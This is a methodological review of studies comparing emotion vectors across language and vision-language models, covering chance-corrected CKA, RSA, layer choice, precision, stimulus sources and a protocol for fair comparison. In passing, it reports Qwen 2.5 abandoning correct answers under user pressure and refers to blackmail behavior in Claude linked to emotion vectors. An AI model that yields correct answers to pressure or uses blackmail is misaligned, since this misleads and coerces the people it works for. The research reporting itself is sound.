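Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the image networks and the captions to the language models. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbors the two models shared. They tried every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with the image networks.

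### Calibrated scores and larger test sets

Gröger and colleagues repeated this test on 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, with and without their correction for chance, which is described in the methods section. They measured how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. More capable language models therefore matched the image models more closely in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

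Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of this result. The correction subtracts a threshold based on the highest chance score among all pairs of layers. For CKA, the chance score depends on a layer's effective dimension, the number of directions over which its activations spread. The pair of layers with the highest chance score may not be the pair that matches best. If a small model's best real score is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, its corrected score is $(0.50-0.20)/(1-0.20) = 0.38$. A larger model with a best real score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35 has a corrected score of only 0.31, although its best match is closer.

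In the first generation of Llama models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues used layers fixed in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their analysis also gives an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shuffles of $n$ items:

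$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variance that a model's $i$-th principal component explains. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's shares of 26% and 15% for the first two components, PR can be at most $1/(0.26^2+0.15^2) \approx 11$. For two models with these proportions, the chance score is at most 0.07 with 171 emotions, far below the 0.96 for pure noise. With only 21 emotions, however, it could be as high as 0.55.

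*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the neighbor evidence. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and they may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing more similar. When the number of candidate neighbors was increased to 15 million, the overlap between an image network, DINOv2, and a three-billion-parameter language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors was kept at 1% of the set. The two models therefore share broad categories but don't agree on which cars, for instance, are most alike.

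The growth in agreement may also have stopped. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models overlapped less with DINOv2 than the original trend predicted, and their overlap seemed to be leveling off.

Agreement between models of the same kind was much higher. With millions of candidates, pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbors. In another test, six language models from different families read long captions of photographs. Koepke and colleagues measured RSA only among captions of the same kind of object, so differences between, say, dogs and teapots could not raise the correlations, which were 0.94 to 0.98. The dispute over the platonic hypothesis is mainly about pictures and text, and these results leave little doubt that language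 models resemble one another closely.

RSA between an image network's representations of pictures and a language model's representations of captions was highest, at 0.75, when the comparison used only the three strongest directions in each model. It fell to 0.55 with all directions included. Nobody in this debate tested emotions, but if emotions follow the same pattern, the two models might represent valence similarly but differ in how they represent the distinction between guilt and shame.

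Shi and colleagues also explain how two models can agree on an order without agreeing on distances. They analyzed two learners with different contrastive objectives and the same data. With enough data, a squared distance of $D$ in one becomes

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

in the other. This function always increases with $D$, so the two learners agree on which of any two pairs is further apart. It also compresses long distances, so CKA stays below 1 however much data they get. A rank correlation ignores such compression. It is therefore a forgiving measure for models with different training objectives, and the largest direct comparison of emotion vectors discussed here uses it.

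### Twelve models and 21 emotions

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, by Jihoon Jeong, compares six models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. It counts them as six families, but two are successive generations of Meta's Llama.

Jeong used 20 emotions, including "afraid", "angry", "blissful", "guilty" and "proud", plus "neutral". He ran each model on short passages that describe a person's emotion in the third person. He recorded the activations at the last token, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 21. He then compared the models by representational similarity analysis (RSA): he computed the cosine similarity between each of the 210 pairs of emotions within each model, then the rank correlation of these similarities between models.

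He chose one layer per model, the one where the average cosine similarity among the 21 centered vectors was lowest, intending to find the layer that separates the emotions best. The criterion doesn't quite do that. Let $u_i$ be the centered vectors scaled to length one. Then

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert^2 = 21 + \sum_{i\ne j}\cos(u_i,u_j) \ge 0$$

so the average cosine can't be lower than $-1/20$. Because centering makes the original vectors add up to zero, the average reaches this minimum whenever they all have the same length. Two tight clusters at opposite ends of one axis would do as well as 21 clearly separated emotions. The criterion therefore mostly rewards vectors of even length. It doesn't involve any other model, though, so it can't have inflated the agreement between models in the way that a search for the best-matching layers would.

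The table lists the results for each base model and its tuned version. Anisotropy here is the average cosine similarity between the activations for twenty neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday."

| Model | Width | Chosen layer (base, tuned) | Anisotropy (base, tuned) | Correlation between base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 1,152 | 9, 15 of 26 | 0.997, 0.982 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 15, 15 of 28 | 0.830, 0.848 | 0.975 |
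| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2,048 | 13, 11 of 24 | 0.854, 0.808 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 11, 11 of 28 | 0.649, 0.627 | 0.918 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 13, 13 of 32 | 0.532, 0.491 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 12, 12 of 32 | 0.642, 0.680 | 0.950 |

Excluding Gemma-3, the correlations between tuned models range from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.92 (the two Llama models), with a mean of 0.83. The nine pairs from different developers average 0.82, while the five pairs of a base model and its tuned version average 0.95. Jeong found no sign that agreement depends on model size. The three pairs in which both models have fewer than 4 billion parameters average 0.83, and the seven pairs that include a larger model average 0.84.

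Jeong concludes that the five models have nearly identical emotion geometry, but the typical correlation of 0.82 could reflect either small differences everywhere or a serious disagreement about two emotions, such as guilt and pride. Suppose that two models place 19 of the 21 emotions identically, but their placements of the other two are unrelated. Those two emotions appear in 38 of the 210 pairs, not counting the pair they form together. If the distances in the 38 pairs are unrelated between the models and all the others match, the correlation is about $1 - 38/210 = 0.82$. The paper gives no results for individual emotions that would show whether the differences are spread out or concentrated in a few emotions.

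### What the agreement could be about

All twelve models read the same passages. According to the paper's appendix, there were only 21 passages, one per emotion, although the main text mentions several per emotion. If the appendix is right, the vector for "guilty" represents a single passage about a guilty person, including its setting, length and closing words. Subtracting the mean largely removes such details in Anthropic's method, where all the emotions share the same topics, but it can't remove them here.

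The models would then agree partly because they process the same 21 texts. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for captions that had nothing to do with emotion. Wolfram and Schein's Twitter example shows how much a text's ending can matter at the last token, which Jeong also used. Jeong's correlations across developers are lower than those for captions, so they aren't evidence that models agree more about emotion than about other things. However, the two studies used different models and layers, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

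*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to the platonic hypothesis on philosophical grounds. It argues that researchers can mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation if they have no independent account of what the representation is about. For emotion vectors, researchers usually get independent evidence by testing the vectors on new texts and steering with them, but Jeong's cross-model correlations include neither.

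Some simple controls would help to interpret the correlations:

- 21 passages without emotional content, to find out how well the models agree about any set of short texts
- a second set of passages for the same emotions, to measure how far each model agrees with itself
- word embeddings or an untrained network, to find out how much of the agreement comes from the wording
- two copies of one model trained from different seeds

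The paper reports none of these. It says that the correlations would be unusually high even for repeated runs of the same model with different seeds, but gives no data. Xing and colleagues found that relations among emotions agreed better across two models than across two kinds of stimuli within one model, which is a further reason to think that shared passages matter.

The shared passages can't explain all of the agreement, because they affect every pair of models, yet base and tuned versions of the same model agree more closely (0.95) than models from different developers do (0.82). Within this set of passages, common weights measurably increase agreement. Post-training changes the relations among emotions very little in these five models. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training changed how strongly Claude activated its emotion vectors in a given situation, but that can happen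 without changing the relations among the vectors.

The two Llama models may be another case of shared weights, although Jeong takes them as evidence that a family's emotion geometry survives a large change of size. Meta has described its small Llama 3.2 models as pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and trained partly on the outputs of Llama 3.1 models. In that case the pair shares weights and teachers, so its correlation of 0.92, about the same as between the two versions of Llama 3.2, is unsurprising. Two sizes of one family trained separately from scratch would be a better test of whether architecture and data alone have this effect.

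Jeong also asks whether models that behave differently represent emotions differently. Under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen 2.5 abandoned a correct answer in 80% of scenarios and Llama 3.2 in 20%. Llama 3.2 was also better at following formal instructions, such as answering in exactly three sentences, scoring 0.85 against 0.61. Their emotion geometries still correlate at 0.81, close to the average. He infers that such differences in behavior arise after the emotion representation, in how the model uses it.

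The inference is weak because neither behavior has an obvious connection to emotion. There is little reason to expect a habit of ignoring format instructions to change the distance between the representations of pride and guilt. Each behavioral score also comes from at most ten scenarios. A better test would use a behavior that emotion vectors are known to affect, such as blackmail in Claude, and compare how strongly two models activate the vectors as well as how the vectors are arranged.

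### The outlier, Gemma-3 1B

The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlates with every other model at only 0.17 to 0.25, including its tuned version at 0.19. The tuned version correlates with the five other tuned models at 0.53 to 0.63. Jeong describes the base model's representation as immature and suggests that post-training organized it, but he also warns that the measurement may have failed.

One problem is the model's anisotropy of 0.997, which means that the activations for any two sentences point in almost the same direction. Jeong considers comparisons unreliable above 0.95. He points out that rescaling the table of similarities can't fix this, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another doesn't change how the similarities rank.

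Anisotropy alone doesn't explain the low correlations. The tuned version has an anisotropy of 0.982, also well above the limit, and still reaches a correlation of 0.63. Subtracting the mean over the emotions also largely removes the direction that all the activations share. An anisotropy of 0.997 means that the part of an activation that varies between sentences is about 0.3% of its squared length, or 5.5% of its length. Storing a number in the 16-bit format that Jeong used changes it by at most 0.05%, so rounding at the last step would change the varying part by only about 1%.

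The wide spread of the base model's similarities is also evidence against Jeong's suggestion that floating-point and tokenizer noise dominates them. Independent noise in 1,152 coordinates would make all the emotions about equally distant, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 among their cosine similarities. The actual standard deviation is 0.333, the highest of all twelve models, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 in the five unproblematic families. A spread that wide suggests that a few directions, which may have nothing to do with emotion, dominate the differences between the passages. One could test this by removing the strongest directions from the activations before calculating the similarities, which Jeong mentions but didn't do.

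The similarity of all eleven correlations is also weak evidence of noise, although Jeong interprets it that way. Ten of the eleven other models largely agree with one another, so a model that disagrees with one of them will disagree with the rest to about the same degree, whatever the cause.

The numerical failure is the more serious problem. From about layer 12 of 26, the base model's calculations returned no valid numbers, probably because of overflow, since the 16-bit format can't hold values above 65,504. Jeong used layer 9 for the base model, which comes before the failure, but the search for the best layer could consider only the layers that worked. It could not have chosen layer 15, which was the tuned model's best layer. The apparent move from layer 9 to layer 15 after post-training could therefore be an artifact, and the correlation of 0.19 compares two quite different stages of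 processing. Repeating the extraction with 32-bit numbers would settle whether the move is real.

Small size is a less convincing explanation. The tuned version is just as small and does much better, and Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, has results similar to those of the larger models. Across the twelve models, anisotropy falls as width rises, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But these are six pairs of closely related models, and only the Gemma-3 pair has about one billion parameters, so we can't separate an effect of size from a peculiarity of Gemma-3.

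The base model's result is therefore best treated as a failed measurement, not as evidence that some language models organize emotion differently. The tuned version's calculations seem to have worked, and its correlations are clearly lower than those of any other tuned model. This makes it the study's best candidate for a real difference in emotion geometry, although its anisotropy leaves that in doubt too.

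### Valence at different depths

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions at nearly every layer of two tuned models: Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers and comes with its full training data, and Gemma-4-E4B, a recent Google model with 42 layers. Each model read its own stories and the other's. At each layer, the researchers correlated the first principal component of the emotion vectors with human valence ratings.

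In Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the highest correlations were between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the stories, which is close to the 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apertus-8B reached them later in the network than Gemma-4-E4B did. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network, passed 0.60 at layer 21 and peaked between layers 23 and 31. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked between layers 13 and 16. With the stories written by Apertus, Gemma's correlation fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers.

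Comparing the two models at the same relative depth would therefore be misleading. Two-thirds of the way through each model, the main axis of emotion in Apertus-8B is valence, while in Gemma-4-E4B it may be almost unrelated to valence. A third of the way through, the reverse holds. Wolfram and Schein's finding about web texts evidently doesn't guarantee that emotion structure appears at corresponding depths.

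However, this correlation can drop even when the model still represents valence. If another difference between the emotions grows slightly stronger than valence, it becomes the first principal component and the correlation drops sharply, even though the emotion vectors have hardly changed. This seems to have happened in Gemma-4-E4B. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the emotion vectors of every pair of layers in that model and found a CKA of at least 0.73, with no break around layer 18. In Apertus-8B, the CKA between early and late layers fell as low as 0.33, which suggests a real reorganization in the middle of the network.

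The valence direction also changed from layer to layer within each model. In Apertus-8B, with its own stories, no two layers' valence directions had a cosine similarity above 0.49. An emotion vector is therefore specific to a layer as well as to a model, so anyone comparing models has to choose which layers to compare.

Van der Ben and colleagues didn't compare the two models with each other. The models' highest correlations with human valence ratings, 0.76 and 0.83, imply only that their valence scores correlate with each other at 0.27 or above, though the actual correlation could be much higher. The researchers also leave open why the depths differ, since the models differ in architecture, training data and post-training.

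Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments written by people instead of stories written by models. Human raters had labeled each comment with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion. For each model, they kept only the comments it had labeled correctly and trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell apart each pair of emotions. They counted two emotions as further apart when the classifier was more accurate.

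They then drew a two-dimensional map of these distances for each layer and rotated and rescaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal. The fit was better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and in 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, including the last 14. In both models, the emotions form a V shape, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Psychologists have found the same shape in human ratings, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal.

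Because Choi and Weber's comments weren't written to illustrate an emotion, the doubts about Jeong's passages apply less to their result. But their analysis includes only comments whose emotion was named correctly, which was about 19% of them for Gemma-2-9B and about 14% for Mistral-7B. Choi and Weber also excluded models from the Qwen and Llama families because these recognized emotions too poorly, although they later repeated the analysis with a much larger Llama model. In Jeong's study, by contrast, small Qwen and Llama models shared most of their emotion geometry with the others. This may be because a model can represent the differences between emotional texts without being able to name the emotion, or because Jeong's passages were easier.

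The emotions were easiest to tell apart at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 48% of the way through, and at layer 27 of Mistral-7B, 84% through. Jeong's criterion selected layer 13 of a Mistral 7B model, at 41%. The two studies may have used different versions of Mistral, but that alone can't explain so large a gap, since they also defined the best layer very differently and gave the models different text. Until researchers agree on a definition, a difference in depth between two models is hard to interpret unless a single study measured both.

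## How the choice of stimuli, extraction method and precision changes the result

If two models score low on a comparison, they may represent emotion differently, or the researchers may have measured them differently. Measuring one model with two procedures helps distinguish these explanations, because any disagreement must come from the procedures. In the two studies that allow the comparison, changing the procedure on the same model usually lowered agreement more than switching to another model did.

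### Two models, each measured in several ways

For the cross-model correlations in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong had every model read the same passages in 16-bit precision. He also had the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write the text themselves. Each model wrote ten texts of up to 256 tokens for each of five story prompts per emotion. He recorded the activations halfway through the generated text, at layer 16 of 32, and subtracted the average for ten neutral stories from each emotion's average.

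He ran this second procedure in 16-bit precision. In an earlier study, his hardware had too little memory for that, so he ran the procedure on the same two models in 8-bit precision, which stores each number as one of 256 values. The table gives the RSA correlations between pairs of measurements of the same model.

| What differs between the two measurements | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
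| Reading passages or generating text, both in 16-bit | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings of the generation procedure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit precision, both generating text | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading in 16-bit or generating in 8-bit | 0.41 | 0.33 |

When different models read the same passages, the correlations between them were 0.74 to 0.92, excluding Gemma-3. Mistral's emotion representations from reading passages are therefore much more similar to Llama's from reading passages than to Mistral's own from writing stories. If one study measured Mistral by reading and another measured Llama by generating, comparing their results could show almost no similarity between the two models, even though they agree closely when measured the same way.

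The generation runs cover 20 emotions, or 190 pairs. If the pairs were independent, correlations between unrelated sets would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Many pairs share an emotion, so the true standard deviation is probably larger. The correlations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09 are therefore all compatible with no agreement.

### What changed besides the method

The first row of the table, which Jeong treats as the pure effect of reading versus generating, also reflects other differences. The reading results come from layer 13 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama, and the generation results come from layer 16. The token position and the subtracted baseline also differ. The prompt that asks for a story presumably names the emotion, and it stays in the model's context while the model writes, so the activations may partly represent the word in the prompt. Anthropic's method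 avoids this by giving the model only the finished stories.

Changing the baseline can be enough to disrupt the relations among emotions. In the earlier model, joy is at (1, 1), calm at (1, −1), fear at (−1, 1) and sadness at (−1, −1) on the axes of valence and arousal, so their mean is (0, 0). If neutral stories lie at (0, −1), as low in arousal as calm and sadness but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, subtracting them instead of the mean adds 1 to every arousal value.

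| Pair | Cosine after subtracting the mean | Cosine after subtracting neutral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 0 | 0.45 |
| Joy–fear | 0 | 0.60 |
| Joy–sadness | −1 | −0.45 |
| Calm–fear | −1 | −0.45 |
| Calm–sadness | 0 | −1 |
| Fear–sadness | 0 | 0.45 |

The two columns describe the same activations, but their rank correlation is only 0.43. Calm and sadness are at right angles in the first column and exact opposites in the second.

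For the second row of his results, Jeong changed eight settings at once. He lists them as follows.

| Setting | One run | The other run |
|---|---|---|
| Story prompts per emotion | 5 | 1 |
| Texts per prompt | 10 | 1 |
| Choice of the next token | Always the most probable | Random, weighted by probability |
| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Position recorded | Middle of the text | Last token |
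| Layer | Middle of the network | The one that best separates the emotions |
| Chat format | Yes | No |
| Baseline | Neutral stories | Mean over the emotions |

His descriptions of the run in the right-hand column, condition B, contradict each other. In the text, he describes B as the 8-bit run from his earlier study and identical to condition D, the run behind the precision result. But in Mistral, B correlates with the 16-bit generation run at 0.02 and D correlates with it at 0.22, so B and D can't be the same. In a figure caption, he describes B as a 16-bit run with the earlier study's original settings. But the other 16-bit run was supposed to copy those settings, so the two would be identical. The list of eight changes is at least consistent with the numbers.

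If the list is right, each emotion vector in B comes from one randomly sampled story of at most 100 tokens. Such vectors would be so noisy that they might not match even a repeat of the same run. The correlations of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore don't support Jeong's conclusion that the settings matter more than the choice between reading and generating. They do show that two studies can both report "emotion vectors from generated text" for the same model and get vectors that are almost uncorrelated. Jeong accordingly limits a claim from his earlier study, that generation separates emotions better than reading does, to the settings he used there.

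### Precision

The correlations of 0.22 and 0.53 between 16-bit and 8-bit runs probably overstate the effect of rounding. The models always chose the most probable next token. If rounding changes one choice, everything the model writes afterwards can change, so the two runs average over different stories. This selection method should also make the ten generations for a prompt practically identical. Each vector would then come from about five different texts instead of fifty, and a few changed stories could move it considerably. Giving a model the same finished text in both precisions would isolate rounding, but none of Jeong's four conditions does this.

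For Mistral, reading in 16-bit agrees better with generating in 8-bit (0.41) than with generating in 16-bit (0.09), even though the 8-bit run differs from it in precision as well as method. The simplest explanation is that Mistral's 16-bit generation run was unusual, perhaps because of a few unrepresentative stories. Every comparison in the first three rows of the table includes that run, so it could have lowered all three of Mistral's values. Llama doesn't show this pattern, since its two generation runs agree with each other better than either agrees with reading.

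The size of the precision effect remains uncertain because there are only two models and one run is doubtful. The large gap between reading and generating in both models is better supported, though its cause is unknown.

The choice of software seems to have little effect on the extracted vectors. Jeong used the TransformerLens library for eight of his twelve models and the standard Hugging Face library for the other four. He extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with both libraries, and the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.999998.

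### The author of the stories

If each model reads only the stories it wrote, as Claude did, a comparison between models also reflects differences between their stories. Van der Ben and colleagues separated these effects by having Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B read each other's stories as well as their own, with nine stories per emotion in each set. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer between the first principal component and human valence ratings, and between the second component and human arousal ratings.

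| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Had each model read only its own stories, Gemma-4-E4B would have seemed to represent arousal and Apertus-8B hardly at all. With Gemma's stories, Apertus-8B does slightly better than Gemma-4-E4B. The apparent difference between the models came from the stories. (The researchers' layer-by-layer results give slightly different peaks for arousal, 0.21 for Apertus-8B and 0.43 for Gemma-4-E4B on their own stories, but the pattern is the same.)

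The low values of 0.17 and 0.21 are not far above what chance might produce. For 171 emotions, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the table reports only the best of 31 layers for Apertus-8B and of 40 for Gemma-4-E4B, which raises the value expected by chance.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they didn't test this. Length is another possibility, since Apertus's stories average about 215 words and Gemma's about 144, and an emotion has more room to fade or change in a longer story. The small number of stories could also matter, because with only nine per emotion, the emotions can't all share the same 100 topics, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove the topics' effect.

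The peak correlation with valence barely depends on which model wrote the stories, but the correlation at a single layer can vary widely. At layer 12 of Gemma-4-E4B, it is 0.06 with Apertus's stories and 0.77 with Gemma's. At layer 20 of Apertus-8B, it is 0.62 with Apertus's stories and 0.20 with Gemma's. A study that fixed one of these layers in advance would reach different conclusions depending on which stories it used.

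Showing that the overall arrangement of emotions doesn't depend on the stories requires computing CKA between the two sets of stories at the same layer. Van der Ben and colleagues draw this conclusion without that comparison. They computed CKA between layers within each set and judged by eye that the two patterns were similar.

### Six emotions from seven sources

Xing and colleagues varied the material more widely. Besides Qwen3-VL and Ministral-3, they studied a third vision-language model of about the same size, InternVL3.5, and all three have a width of 4,096. Each model processed material for Ekman's six emotions from seven sources:

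- stories written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL, with 1,200 stories per emotion in each set
- photographs of real faces from AffectNet (3,000 per emotion) and RAF-DB (between 281 and 500 per emotion), two collections that researchers use to study facial expressions
- computer-generated portraits and scenes, 3,000 of each per emotion

Three models and seven sources give 21 sets of vectors. The median RSAs given earlier are 0.95 for the 21 pairs of sets with the same source but different models, and 0.66 for the 63 pairs with the same model but different sources.

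Part of this gap comes from the RAF-DB vectors, whose median RSA with the other sources in the same model is only 0.04. Without RAF-DB, the median between sources rises to 0.75, still well below 0.95. The RAF-DB vectors place disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, while most other sources place disgust near anger and fear near surprise. This unusual arrangement is similar across all three models, with RSA between 0.87 and 0.93.

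Xing and colleagues looked for the 50 test photographs whose activations in Qwen3-VL were most similar to the RAF-DB disgust vector. Only 8% were labeled "disgust", while 46% were labeled "happiness" and 44% "neutral". With AffectNet vectors and photographs, 80% were labeled "disgust". The RAF-DB vectors still have some use for recognizing disgust, since a classifier that had to choose among the six emotions recognized 60% of the disgusted faces in RAF-DB. The smaller number of photographs in RAF-DB probably doesn't explain the difference between the datasets, because AffectNet's RSA with the stories by Qwen3-Max hardly changed when the researchers randomly reduced AffectNet to 377 images per emotion.

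Qwen3-VL and Ministral-3 represent disgust in largely the same way when they are given the same faces. If one research group had measured Qwen3-VL on AffectNet and another had measured Ministral-3 on RAF-DB, they might have concluded that the two models represent it differently.

The figure of 0.95 needs some caution because InternVL3.5 contains a language model based on Qwen3. One of the three pairs of models therefore partly shares a lineage, and that pair's emotion vectors from stories have cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.94 without any alignment. Shared lineage can't explain all of the agreement, since Ministral-3 also agrees closely with both other models on the relations among emotions. But as in Jeong's study, the models agree partly because they process identical material.

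### Why CKA hides much of the difference

The median CKA is 0.99 when the model changes and 0.90 when the source changes. The 0.90 is only weak evidence that changing the source has little effect, because CKA scores are high by chance when there are so few vectors. Applying Shi and colleagues' chance formula to the variances reported by Xing and colleagues gives an expected score for randomly paired emotions of between 0.63 and 0.89, depending on the two sets, and typically about 0.75. The lowest CKA between two sources, 0.69, may therefore be no better than chance.

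If we rescale CKA so that 0.75 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, the median of 0.99 becomes

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = 0.96$$

and the median of 0.90 becomes 0.60. These are close to the RSA medians of 0.95 and 0.66, so the two measures agree once we allow for chance.

The held-out emotion test seems to contradict both, but its scores within one model and between models are not on the same scale. Within one model, rotations from one author's stories to another's predicted the left-out emotion with an average cosine of 0.59 to 0.73. Between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, with the same source for both, the average was only 0.13 to 0.45. Five emotions leave most of a rotation undetermined, and Xing and colleagues fill in the rest by changing as little as possible. Within one model this is nearly the right answer, because vectors from two sets of stories already have an average cosine of 0.60 to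 0.71. It doesn't help between models with unrelated axes.

### Arousal, human ratings and the selection of examples

In Xing and colleagues' three models, how well the second principal component correlated with human arousal ratings depended on which model wrote the stories. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL wrote their stories from the same prompt, but the correlation, averaged over the three models, was 0.28 for Qwen3-Max's stories and 0.80 for Qwen3-VL's. For each set of stories, the three models' correlations differed by at most 0.07. Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only six emotions, but the result matches the one from Apertus and Gemma.

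Close agreement with human ratings doesn't make a source trustworthy. Of the seven sources, RAF-DB had the highest average correlation with arousal (0.89) but also the most unusual relations among emotions.

The choice of human ratings also affects the score slightly. Across the 21 sets, the median correlation with Russell and Mehrabian's arousal ratings was 0.58, compared with 0.66 for those in a newer 20,000-word lexicon. Van der Ben and colleagues used the newer lexicon, while the 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

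Researchers sometimes keep only examples that a model recognizes correctly. When Xing and colleagues did this for AffectNet, using Qwen3-VL's answers, InternVL3.5's correlation with arousal rose from 0.03 to 0.63. Random subsets of the same size left it at 0.03, so the increase came from the selection. But while selection raised the three models' correlations to about 0.8 with Qwen3-Max's stories, it lowered them from about 0.8 to between 0.59 and 0.66 with Qwen3-VL's. Choi and Weber selected Reddit comments separately for each model, so their maps of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B come from different comments, which may explain some of the differences between the maps.

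### Exchanging vectors between datasets

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) found a common emotion representation in the later layers of language models across diverse datasets and prompts. Emotion vectors from one dataset could replace those from another with little effect on performance.

Vectors extracted from one dataset can classify emotions in another even if the relations among the vectors change with the dataset. Each vector only has to respond more strongly to its own emotion than the other vectors do, regardless of whether disgust is closer to anger or to happiness. In Xing and colleagues' study, classifiers made from RAF-DB, an unusual source, still recognized 38% to 42% of AffectNet faces correctly, compared with 17% for guessing and 51% for Qwen3-VL's vectors from AffectNet itself. The choice of dataset may therefore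 matter less for a monitor that only has to detect fear than for a comparison of how two models organize emotion.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Give both models the same finished texts or pictures, and don't rely on stories that one of them wrote. Apertus-8B's best correlation with arousal went from 0.17 to 0.45 when it read another model's stories.

2. Use at least two independently made sets of material, and compare model A on the first set with model B on the second. The models then can't agree just because they read the same words. Different material lowers the score even within one model, which an approximate correction takes into account:

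$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho_{A1,B2}}{\sqrt{\rho_{A1,A2}\;\rho_{B1,B2}}}$$

Here $\rho_{A1,B2}$ is the RSA between model A on set 1 and model B on set 2, and the other terms compare each model with itself across the two sets. In Xing and colleagues' study, a model's RSA with itself across two sources is typically 0.75 when neither source is RAF-DB. If both models have that value, a correlation of 0.70 between them becomes 0.93 after correction. The study's data include 126 pairs in which both the model and the source differ, so Xing and colleagues could already calculate the corrected correlation.

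3. Use many texts per emotion and the same topics for every emotion. With nine stories, or the single story that Jeong seems to have used in one run, accidents of plot can shape the vector.

4. Choose the token position, baseline and prompt format before looking at the results, keep them the same for both models, and publish them. Runs that differed in eight such settings correlated at 0.02 and 0.03.

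5. Measure every layer of both models and report the whole curve. At one layer of Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation with valence was 0.06 or 0.77 depending on the stories. This matters most for pictures: in Xing and colleagues' models, the relations among emotions hardly changed between layers for stories by Qwen3-Max but changed considerably for AffectNet faces.

6. Run both models in the same precision. If that isn't possible, give one model identical text in both precisions to find out how much rounding changes the vectors.

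7. Apply the same selection of examples to both models, and report the results without selection as well. Selection moved InternVL3.5's correlation with arousal from 0.03 to 0.63.

8. Calculate the score expected by chance, especially for CKA with few emotions, where it can be as high as 0.89.

9. Report results for each emotion. The low RSA of RAF-DB comes mainly from disgust and fear, which an overall score can't reveal.

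10. State whether the models share weights or a teacher. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL have different names and developers, but their emotion vectors from stories are nearly the same.

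## Moving emotion directions from one model to another

Researchers need a map from one model's coordinates to the other's to use a fear detector from one model in an unrelated one. Experiments suggest that the texts or pictures used to fit the map often matter more than whether the models have the same family or size. Shared weights are an exception because they can make a map unnecessary.

### Rotations fitted on pictures

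Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL without using any emotion vectors. They showed both models the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, animals and scenes, and averaged each model's activations over each picture. They used Procrustes alignment to fit the rotation to these averages, then applied it unchanged to Ministral-3's six emotion vectors, derived from AffectNet faces.

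The average cosine between matching emotions was 0.00 without a map, 0.47 with the ImageNet rotation, and 0.70 with a rotation fitted on 3,000 neutral faces. The cosines for the six individual emotions were close to these averages, ranging from 0.40 to 0.55 with ImageNet and from 0.66 to 0.76 with neutral faces.

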